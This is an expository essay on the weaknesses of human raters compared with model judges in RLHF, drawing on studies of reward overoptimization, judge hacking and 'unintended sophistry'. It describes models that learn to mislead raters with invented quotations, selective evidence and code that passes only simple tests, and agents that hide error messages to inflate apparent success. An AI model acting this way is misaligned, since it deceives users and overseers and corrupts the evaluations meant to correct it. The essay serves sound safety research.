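# Human evaluator weaknesses that model judges do not reproduce

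## Human ratings in training, and replacing the rater with a model

A language model that has only learned to predict text from the internet makes a poor assistant. Developers close much of the gap with human ratings. They pay people to mark the better of a model's outputs, train the model to produce outputs like those, and then use ratings again to check whether the training worked. A person who scores or compares outputs for either purpose is a human rater. In recent years developers have increasingly given this work to other language models, which are faster and cheaper. But people make characteristic mistakes when they rate, and training can reinforce the outputs those mistakes favor. If a model rater does not make the same mistakes, a test that relies on it may fail to detect the damage.

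### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the data yielded many times that number of pairs.

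From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. If output A gets the score r(A) and output B gets r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that a person prefers A, and a one-point lead for A means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether A is true.

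In the last step the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy, answers prompts while the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels at all. They also subtracted a penalty from the score:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty that grows when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the starting model did, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty guards against overoptimization, in which training too hard on an imperfect score raises the score while true quality stalls or falls.

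The reward models predicted contractors' choices roughly as well as one contractor predicts another. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a cross-check, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on with 72 percent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70 percent. These figures measure agreement with people and are little evidence of whether those people were right.

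### Correctness, rating and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. It distinguishes three quantities. True correctness is whether an output meets a standard that does not depend on the rater. A program is correct if it passes a full set of tests, and an answer is correct if it matches what several experts agreed on without a time limit. The human rating is one person's judgment, usually made under a time limit. The training score is the number the algorithm increases, usually the output of a reward model.

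Unhurried experts are too expensive for large-scale training or testing, so developers settle for ratings from hurried individuals. Even hurried individuals cost too much to rate every answer that the policy produces during training, so developers use a reward model to predict their ratings. The raters' errors carry over to these predictions. For example, if raters fall for rhetoric, a reward model that predicts their ratings well will give rhetoric a high score.

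Two rates show whether rating and correctness have come apart. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that a rater accepts as correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them rightly, and a rater accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The approval rate is 60 percent and the false positive rate 25 percent. After further training the model still gets 60 right, and the rater still accepts 50 of those, but now also accepts 20 of the wrong ones. Approval has climbed to 70 percent. Anyone who looks only at that figure sees a better model, when in fact correctness has not moved and a wrong answer now has an even chance of getting through. (Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, so that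 a change in which questions it fails cannot distort the comparison.)

Four human weaknesses could make the rates diverge in this way. Raters have limited time, and someone with a few minutes for a long text or program checks part of it and guesses at the rest. A skilful argument can persuade them to approve a false claim. They get tired, and may read the two-hundredth output of a shift less closely than the tenth. They also tend to trust confident explanations. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long, or sycophantic (telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy).

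### What a model judge is, and why researchers use one

A model judge is a language model that rates text in place of a person. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) defines the practice by its simplest form, in which researchers feed text from one model directly into another for evaluation. The judge receives the output and written criteria, then returns a score, a choice between two outputs, or a verdict with reasons.

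A model judge differs from a reward model, though both give ratings. Developers usually train a reward model on the choices of a particular group of people, so it tends to reproduce their errors along with their taste. A model judge is more often a general-purpose model following instructions. It may have picked up human errors from the text and ratings in its own training, but these are not necessarily the same errors, or equally large.

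The appeal of replacing human raters with a model is mostly that it saves money and time. Labeling by an expert oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some of those tasks take several hours each. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), an analysis of job postings, cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model judge cut evaluation time by 96 percent compared with human experts. The same analysis concludes that model judges are most reliable when researchers pair them with human annotators, which reduces the savings.

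The other advantage of model judges is that researchers can have them score the same output again next month, under the same instructions, without tiredness affecting the result. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency from accuracy. It has two model judges score 300 responses three times each and compares their scores with the combined ratings of nine people.

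Careful researchers check a model judge against people before relying on it. A typical example is *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on the internals of language models. Three graduate students each annotated 50 items per task, and the researchers ran a statistical test of whether a model could replace a member of such a group. The judge for one task scored 0.89 on the test's measure of fit with the group, compared with 0.81 for the humans, and the judge for the other task scored nearly the same as the humans. Both judges passed the test. This is reasonable evidence for using them on similar items, but weaker evidence for using them on outputs from a policy trained for a long time to maximize human approval, because a sample of ordinary items may contain few of the wrong answers that people find especially convincing.

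### Training signal and measurement

A model can replace a human rater at two points. During training, it can provide the training signal, which is the comparisons or scores used to update the policy. After training, it can evaluate the finished policy.

Ouyang and colleagues used human raters for both training and the final evaluation, but the raters' priorities differed. When rating for training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

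When people provide the training signal and a model judge measures the result, the policy can learn habits that mislead people, but the test cannot show whether those habits work on people because no person takes part in it. If the roles are reversed, human mistakes do not directly shape the policy. Any bad habits it learns will suit the model judge, and they may or may not mislead the people who measure the result. A model judge that is more accurate than people will give a better count of correct answers, but it cannot measure how often people accept wrong ones, which is the human false positive rate.

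Laboratories now use models at both points. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early case in training, in which GPT-4's developers used classifiers made from GPT-4 itself as a source of reward. The classifiers checked whether outputs broke rules that people had written. Researchers outside the large companies have AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates human feedback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses, guided by a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have, and that these rankings can be used to train later versions. People still do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with those models in September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers. It also mentions that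 the grader in a reinforcement learning task may be a language model or a fixed rule.

In evaluation, the model judge does most of the scoring. For the same system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model in which one model probed the behavior of another in invented scenarios. A judge model, Claude Mythos 5, then scored every session on several dozen dimensions, producing more than 100,000 scores for each model under test. Human experts read hundreds of transcripts. Anthropic's headline result in July 2026, that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date, relied on scores from this kind of automated audit. In February, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, had objected in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing as thezvi, that most of what appeared in that model's card was Claude doing the evaluating.

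Manual review can be important even when people read only hundreds of transcripts. During the training of Mythos 5.1, it revealed that some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and that the scoring rewarded attempts to guess one. Anthropic notes that in such complicated settings its model-based classifiers often could not tell whether a given trick should count as cheating. In the same document, it declined to draw a conclusion from a test of how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign, because the scores had bunched near the top and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

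Other laboratories also seem to mix automated and human evaluation, though there is less evidence about them. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review, and that Google DeepMind combines them with manual attempts to break the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards, partly because the graders have changed. Laboratories still use human participants for some questions. In the biology trials for Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi summarizes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This evidence is not a count for the industry, but it does show that model judges are routine in both roles at one leading laboratory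 and that automated testing is a large part of safety evaluation at others.

### The opposite substitution

Before language models were good enough to rate much, Irving and Askell (2019), two researchers at OpenAI, proposed the opposite substitution, using people in place of models. Their paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, starts from a training scheme called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the systems train to win. The hope is that the most convincing argument will also be the true one, because an honest debater can expose the other's lies, but this depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct the judge's biases if the judge was good enough, and that otherwise the systems would learn to win by exploiting those biases. They did not know whether people are good enough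 and saw no way to find out by reasoning about it.

The AI systems of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed a social science experiment in which people would play the debaters. The judge remained a person, as in the original scheme, because they wanted to study human judges and could study the machines later. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), gives a small example of what such experiments can detect: people rate the wrongness of an action differently depending on whether the word "morally" appears in the question.

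The proposal acknowledges several weaknesses. People are "slow and expensive" relative to computers on many tasks. An experimenter has to know the right answer to tell whether the judge was fooled, which rules out the hard questions that debate is meant for. Human liars give themselves away through hesitation or tone, so honesty may win for reasons that would not apply to machines. Now that language models can argue fluently, there is little practical reason left to use human debaters, but the case for a human judge did not depend on that limitation.

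In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, a layperson's mistake exposed a flaw in the debate rules. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, argued a question in theoretical computer science in front of the layperson. The layperson picked the liar, as did the others who later read the transcript, because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. For the next debate, the researchers changed the rules to let the judge ask questions throughout. A judge that had understood the question from the start might have picked the honest debater, and the flaw in the rules would have remained.

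## Why a failure can disappear when the rater changes

Like the flaw in Irving and Askell's debate rules, some failures of trained models show up only when the rater makes a particular mistake. A model judge can hide such failures if training makes the policy give more of the wrong answers its rater accepts, and if people and models accept partly different wrong answers. Changing the rater during training would then change which errors the policy learns, and changing it during evaluation would change which errors anyone notices.

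### Training finds the errors its rater accepts

Training can reinforce an error only if the policy sometimes makes it and the rater sometimes accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) calls the product of these two rates exposure. Suppose a policy gives 256 answers per training step and uses some trick in 2 percent of them, and the judge accepts the trick 60 percent of the time. The trick then earns about three rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time but the policy uses in only 0.5 percent of answers earns about one.

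Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with model judges as the only source of reward. In 12 of their 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, and in all 12 it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. Only six of those runs started with the trick that the judge accepted most often.

These tricks were crude, such as answering with a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". They were so rare in the original model (19 of about 175,000 answers) that the researchers had to add them to its training data first. The policy exploited them only on hard problems, where it seldom earned a reward with a correct answer. So a rater's weakness may do no harm in training if the policy never produces an answer that exploits it, or if correct answers are easy to find.

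*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes experiments in which the wrong answers look like real work and nobody had to plant them. Wang trained small models on school mathematics, using judges that received the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. Under one judge, the false positive rate rose from 36 to 78 percent, while the policy's accuracy on problems outside the training set went from 61 to 59 percent. When Wang rewarded the same policy for matching the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so it had room to improve. A smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with the answer key. In one solution that a stronger judge accepted, every step is right until the end, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

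Both experiments used model judges, but the mechanism does not require them. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF based on human preferences, people accepted more of a model's wrong answers even though it had not improved at the tasks.

### People and models accept partly different errors

Wrong answers that earn reward fall into three groups: human-only errors, which people accept but a model judge rejects; model-only errors, which a model judge accepts but people reject; and shared errors, which both accept. If neither accepts an answer, the error earns no reward and any test will catch it. A bug in a long program may be a human-only error if a hurried person approves the program without reading the part that contains the bug, while a model judge that processes the whole program rejects it. A single bracket offered as the solution to a mathematics problem is a model-only error, since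 no attentive person would accept it, but one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested did so on 63 percent of problems. A wrong sum at the end of a fluent solution could easily be a shared error.

| Who accepts the wrong answer | People train, a model judge tests | A model judge trains, people test |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | Training rewards it. The judge rejects it, so the test does not show that it fools people. | Training does not reward it. |
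| Only the model judge | Training does not reward it, but any that occur raise the test score. | Training rewards it, and people notice. |
| Both | Training rewards it, and the test counts it as correct. | Training rewards it, and the test counts it as correct. |

A failure can disappear in the way the argument describes only if there are wrong answers that people accept, the judge rejects, and training makes more common. It is not enough for people and models to make different mistakes in general, because a judge could rate poetry differently from people and still share every weakness that matters in a programming task.

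Known biases are only a rough guide to which failures disappear when the rater changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists biases studied in model judges. People share several of them, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers that cite an authority. Others, such as a model's preference for its own outputs, have no close equivalent in a person rating a machine's work. Even when a person and a model both favor long answers, different long answers may mislead them.

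Standard checks of a judge against people do not settle this either. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) argues that most measure whether the judge reproduces human scores or rankings, which gives little information about whether people and models find the same items difficult. There is some direct evidence that people and models notice different things. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that, in tests on real user data, model judges consistently preferred revisions made without the users' feedback, although these fixed the problem less often. The judges may have been responding to some other merit of those revisions, but a developer who relied on them would have chosen the versions that fixed fewer problems.

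Adding more model judges is unlikely to help much, because models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 percent of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among more accurate models, so better judges may agree more even when they are wrong. A panel of models can look varied without reproducing human weaknesses such as fatigue or susceptibility to rhetoric.

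### A worked example

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and every rater approves 80 percent of the correct ones. Human raters approve 40 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards, because the wrong answers have become more persuasive. A model judge approves 20 percent of the wrong answers both times.

| | Before training | After training |
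|---|---|---|
| True correctness | 50% | 50% |
| People's approval rate | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 65% = 72.5% |
| Model judge's approval rate | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% |

People's approval has risen by 12.5 points, and all of the increase comes from wrong answers. The model judge's approval rate is 50 percent both times, which matches true correctness only because the judge rejects as many correct answers as it accepts wrong ones. A researcher with only the judge's figures would conclude that training had no effect, which is true of correctness. But anyone who uses the trained model now faces wrong answers that people accept 65 percent of the time.

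If the same judge supplies the training signal, the incentive changes as well. Human raters approve 40 percent of ordinary wrong answers and 65 percent of persuasive ones, so training favors the persuasive ones. The model judge approves 20 percent of both, so training still rewards some wrong answers but gives no extra reward for making them more persuasive to people. The policy may never develop this failure, and in that case a researcher who studies RLHF by simulating the raters with such a judge would not see it.

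After training, people accept 65 of 100 wrong answers and the judge accepts 20, but these rates do not determine how many errors they share. If the judge's 20 are all among the people's 65, there are 20 shared errors, 45 human-only errors and no model-only errors. If the two sets of verdicts are independent, the expected numbers are 13, 52 and 7. Researchers would need people and the judge to rate the same answers to find out which case is closer to the truth.

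### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also approve bad work because the evidence of the problem is missing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this case mathematically. They imagine an AI agent that installs software by typing commands, and a person who sees only a log of the output. Several sequences of events can produce the same log, so the person has to guess which one occurred.

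In their model, each history s has a true value G(s), and the rater who sees log o believes with probability B(s|o) that s is what happened. The rater values the log at the average over those beliefs:

V(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s)

The rater then chooses between logs according to the formula that reward models use, with V, the apparent value, in place of the score, so the rater usually prefers the log with the higher V. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore trains the policy to maximize V rather than G.

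The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which V exceeds G, or zero if it does not, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds V. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its average apparent value is higher too.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its average true value is lower too.

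They prove that when each history always produces the same log, and RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select. Apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both.

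Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that has installed graphics drivers and now tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent has suppressed error messages to hide the failure. If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there, for a true value of 1, or it tried CUDA and hid the failure, for a true value of −5. A rater who considers these equally likely values the log at −2, which is still better than the −4 for a failure reported openly. If the installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 points on average but is actually worth 3, while reporting them is worth 3.5 on both measures. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, honest reporting would score higher only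 if the rater were more than 83 percent sure that a log mentioning only the drivers concealed a failure.

Overjustification occurs when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose the agent has installed Python and tries to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The ordinary command reports only errors, so the log is silent when the installation succeeds. Success is worth 5 points and failure loses 1. The agent can ask for detailed output that proves success, but the user dislikes the clutter, which subtracts 1 point in this illustration. If the rater sees only a 10 percent chance that a silent log means success, the 5 points for success count as only 0.5, while a success shown in detailed output earns 4. When the installation succeeds half the time, training selects detailed output if the rater's trust in a silent log is below 30 percent. Above 30 percent, the agent does better by skipping NumPy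 and letting the rater assume that it was installed, which is deceptive inflation again.

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions by training an agent on the choices of a simulated rater. The agent changed its behavior where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and nearly always did in the NumPy one. These are toy problems, and the analysis unrealistically assumes that raters calculate averages over every possible history and treats them all as one person with fixed beliefs. Lang and colleagues think these simplifications are optimistic and that problems in practice could be at least as bad.

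The proof does not require a human rater. A model judge with the same log and the same beliefs would also reward the agent for hiding errors, so this is a shared error. Replacing the person changes the outcome only if the judge sees more or interprets silence differently. Real logs can run to thousands of lines, and a model can process all of them where a person would skim, so an error recorded in the log may mislead only human raters.

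However, giving a judge more information does not guarantee a better verdict. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests whether model judges can detect agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.640 without the full task specification and 0.632 with it. The judges also gave higher failure ratings to failures that the agents admitted than to false claims of success, a mistake that a person might well make too.

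### A gold model in the place of the human

The best-known study of overoptimization uses a model in place of human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how true quality changes as training pushes harder on an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labeled 100,000 comparisons by marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred, then used these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's outputs.

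The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues express this with a distance d, the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

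R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial gain and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline began later. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made training stop earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

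The study shows what happens when a proxy accepts answers that the gold model rejects, but it cannot detect the gold model's own errors because it defines quality as the gold model's score. OpenAI had trained the gold model on ratings from its InstructGPT contractors, so the model may share their errors, and a policy that learned to exploit those errors would appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their setup would miss failures like one they mention, in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

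Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and also tests noisy preferences, in which the worse answer sometimes wins by chance. In the paper's mathematical model, this noise matters less as comparisons accumulate. But mistakes that always favor the same kind of answer do not average out, and more ratings from a persuadable person train the proxy to predict more precisely what persuades them. A related study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), uses GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, so GPT-4's errors count as quality. Such experiments contain no human-only errors unless researchers deliberately build them into the substitute.

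### Whether models inherit human weaknesses

The main objection to the argument is that model judges may have absorbed human weaknesses from the human text and ratings they were trained on. If so, few errors will be unique to human raters.

A judge that inherits the weakness would help researchers only in part. In the worked example, suppose the judge's false positive rate rises by 25 points, as people's does, from 20 to 45 percent. Its approval rate then climbs from 50 to 62.5 percent, which a researcher without an answer key would mistake for progress. A researcher with a key could discover the problem without recruiting anyone. But if the judge inherits less of the weakness and its false positive rate rises by only 10 points, even that researcher will underestimate the effect on people.

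There is good evidence that models inherit some human weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in everyday reasoning problems could make both people and models more or less accurate. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and wording, one model's answers correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as the participants' answers correlated with one another.

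Models only partly inherit human biases. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight well-known human biases, and the models behaved as the bias predicts in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of instances. Training on human ratings (RLHF) can even make a model less like a person. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) argues that RLHF suppresses harmful behavior and reduces variety, which makes models poor stand-ins for people in experiments.

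Whether a failure disappears also depends on which weakness caused it. A model can learn a preference for confident prose from text and ratings, but it is less likely to acquire fatigue that way. A reward model trained on tired raters' work may learn some of their mistakes, but it will not get worse over the course of a shift. Some researchers choose model judges for this reason. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) justifies its panel of model judges partly on the grounds that they do not tire and are resistant to persuasion. Such a panel is sensible for measuring bias in text, but it would be a poor choice for finding out whether the text persuades people.

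Settling the objection would require comparing errors item by item. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) does this for 3,202 multiple-choice questions, checking whether a model that errs picks the wrong option that most students pick. But solving a problem is a different task from judging someone else's solution. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) comes closer to rating. It showed 19 students and three model raters answers to 40 mathematics problems, sometimes with a justification and sometimes without, to test whether a justification affects both kinds of rater in the same way.

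A decisive test would use wrong answers from the same policy before and after training on human ratings, with an answer key hidden from both people and judges. If the judge's false positive rate rose about as much as people's, and on the same answers, the objection that judges share the weakness would hold for that judge and task. If only people's rate rose, using the judge in their place would not reveal the failure. Varying people's time limits and shift lengths would show how much of any difference comes from rating conditions. If a judge did share the weakness, the method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) could help trace its source. The study varies the base model, fine-tuning data and random seed separately to see which of these factors 32 cognitive biases depend on. A weakness that comes mainly from fine-tuning data could disappear in the next version of the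 judge, and researchers would then have to repeat the comparison with people.

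## The experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing to people

Wen and colleagues ran the human half of that test, although they trained the model on a stand-in for human ratings. They were looking for "unintended sophistry", their term for a model getting better at convincing people of wrong answers without anyone intending to train it to do so.

The word "unintended" distinguishes Wen and colleagues' experiment from earlier ones, in which researchers deliberately made models misleading, for instance by instructing them to deceive people or by fine-tuning them on subtly flawed programs. Those experiments didn't show whether ordinary training, meant only to make a model helpful, could also make it misleading. Wen and colleagues argue that it can, but critics have since questioned whether their training was ordinary enough to show this.

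### Two tasks with an answer key

The first task is reading comprehension, using questions from a dataset called QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Each question originally has four options, and three to five people, working without a time limit, settled which one is right. Wen and colleagues kept the right option and the most popular wrong one, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. The model has to choose one and write an argument for its choice.

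The second task is programming. The model reads a problem description from a collection called APPS and writes a Python program to solve it. The problems have 34 tests on average, and a correct program must pass all of the tests for its problem.

The experiment used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers first fine-tuned the reading model on 531 example answers with arguments and the programming model on 2,148 reference programs. These fine-tuned models are the "before" versions, and the "after" versions are the same models after reinforcement learning.

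### Three stand-ins for a human rater

No person rated anything during reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues used three automatic training signals instead, two for reading and one for programming.

One reward signal for the reading task was a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 verdicts from an earlier debate study, in which people judged similar answers and arguments without a time limit. The other was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Developers commonly use Chatbot Arena data to train and compare models, so the researchers describe their method as standard.

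For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their raters often wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided large numbers or complicated text as inputs. So the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the APPS set, defined as those the model had passed most often before this training.

This rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Human verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49. A policy that learned to satisfy the rule was therefore learning to win human approval more than to be correct.

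### How people judged the answers

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a training round. They dropped people who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They dropped careless raters and some whose submissions read as if ChatGPT had written them. The remaining raters were probably better than the anonymous users whose votes make up much public feedback data.

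Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program on them. Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and anything above 50 counted as acceptance. They did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

They were also paid more for correct verdicts. On reading questions, a correct verdict earned $3 and any other verdict earned $1.50. On programs, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was incorrect. The scheme discouraged "unsure" answers, so Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

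Each task used 250 questions. Both versions of the model were right on about 100 of them, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match the full set of questions. The false positive rates were calculated only from the roughly 100 questions in each setting that both versions got wrong.

### Approval rose while correctness stayed flat

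| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can cause large changes in behavior, lists that change as a 1.8-point drop under the general reward model.

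The error rates show how hard the reading task was. Raters had three minutes to read 4,000 words, too little time to read carefully, and they were wrong more than 40 percent of the time even before the model's training. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, worse than random guessing.

A rater can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, and the approval and error rates together show which mistake became more common. If correctness did not change, the programming figures imply that accepted wrong programs rose by about 14 points as a share of all programs, while rejected right programs stayed level. With the task-specific reward model, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and rejected right answers by about 5. Training with that model seems to have made right answers harder to recognize as well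 as wrong ones more convincing.

A few gullible raters could have distorted the average, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two versions. The error rate was higher after training for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward model, for 76 percent with the general one, and for nine of the ten programmers. In a statistical test, the probability of an average increase this large if training had no effect was 0.003 for both reading settings and 0.049 for programming. The programming figure is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with ten people.

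Less effort does not explain the result either. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from before and after the model's training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Both groups were fairly sure of their mistakes. After the model was trained, readers more often marked wrong answers as correct with 100 percent confidence, while programmers mostly moved to 75 percent, perhaps because they knew difficult programs tend to have bugs.

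The researchers then trained on true correctness, rewarding the model only when its reading answer was right or its program passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect signals. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

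The comparison is fairly free of confounds for programming, where raters' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. It is less so for reading, because the reward ignored the argument and so did not encourage the model to write a good one. Raters often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection. The low false positive rate may therefore come partly from arguments that were poor whether the answer was right or wrong.

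### How the wrong answers convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. One question asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The trained model wrongly claimed that publishers would gain funds, and supported this with invented quotations that mentioned economists by name and billions of dollars a year for the British and American economies. A rater accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics" indicated that it was correct. Even if real, the figures were about national economies and had no direct bearing on publishers' income.

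Sometimes the model quoted real fragments of the passage instead. One question was whether a group in a science fiction story, the Belphins, were robots or an alien race. Both the untrained and trained versions wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. The rater noticed that the untrained model's quotation did not show what it claimed, but accepted the lines the trained model selected as sufficient evidence. Checking that the quotations appeared in the passage would not have exposed this error, because the choice of lines was misleading.

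Training also made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending option A and ended with reasons for option B, so the rater could tell that something was wrong. After training, the faulty step tended to be inside a plausible chain of causes, where a rater with three minutes could easily miss it.

Wrong programs from the trained model instead convinced raters by passing the tests that raters wrote themselves, typically three to five, even though the model had never seen those tests during training. This is probably because people write simple tests, and training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the rater's first test.

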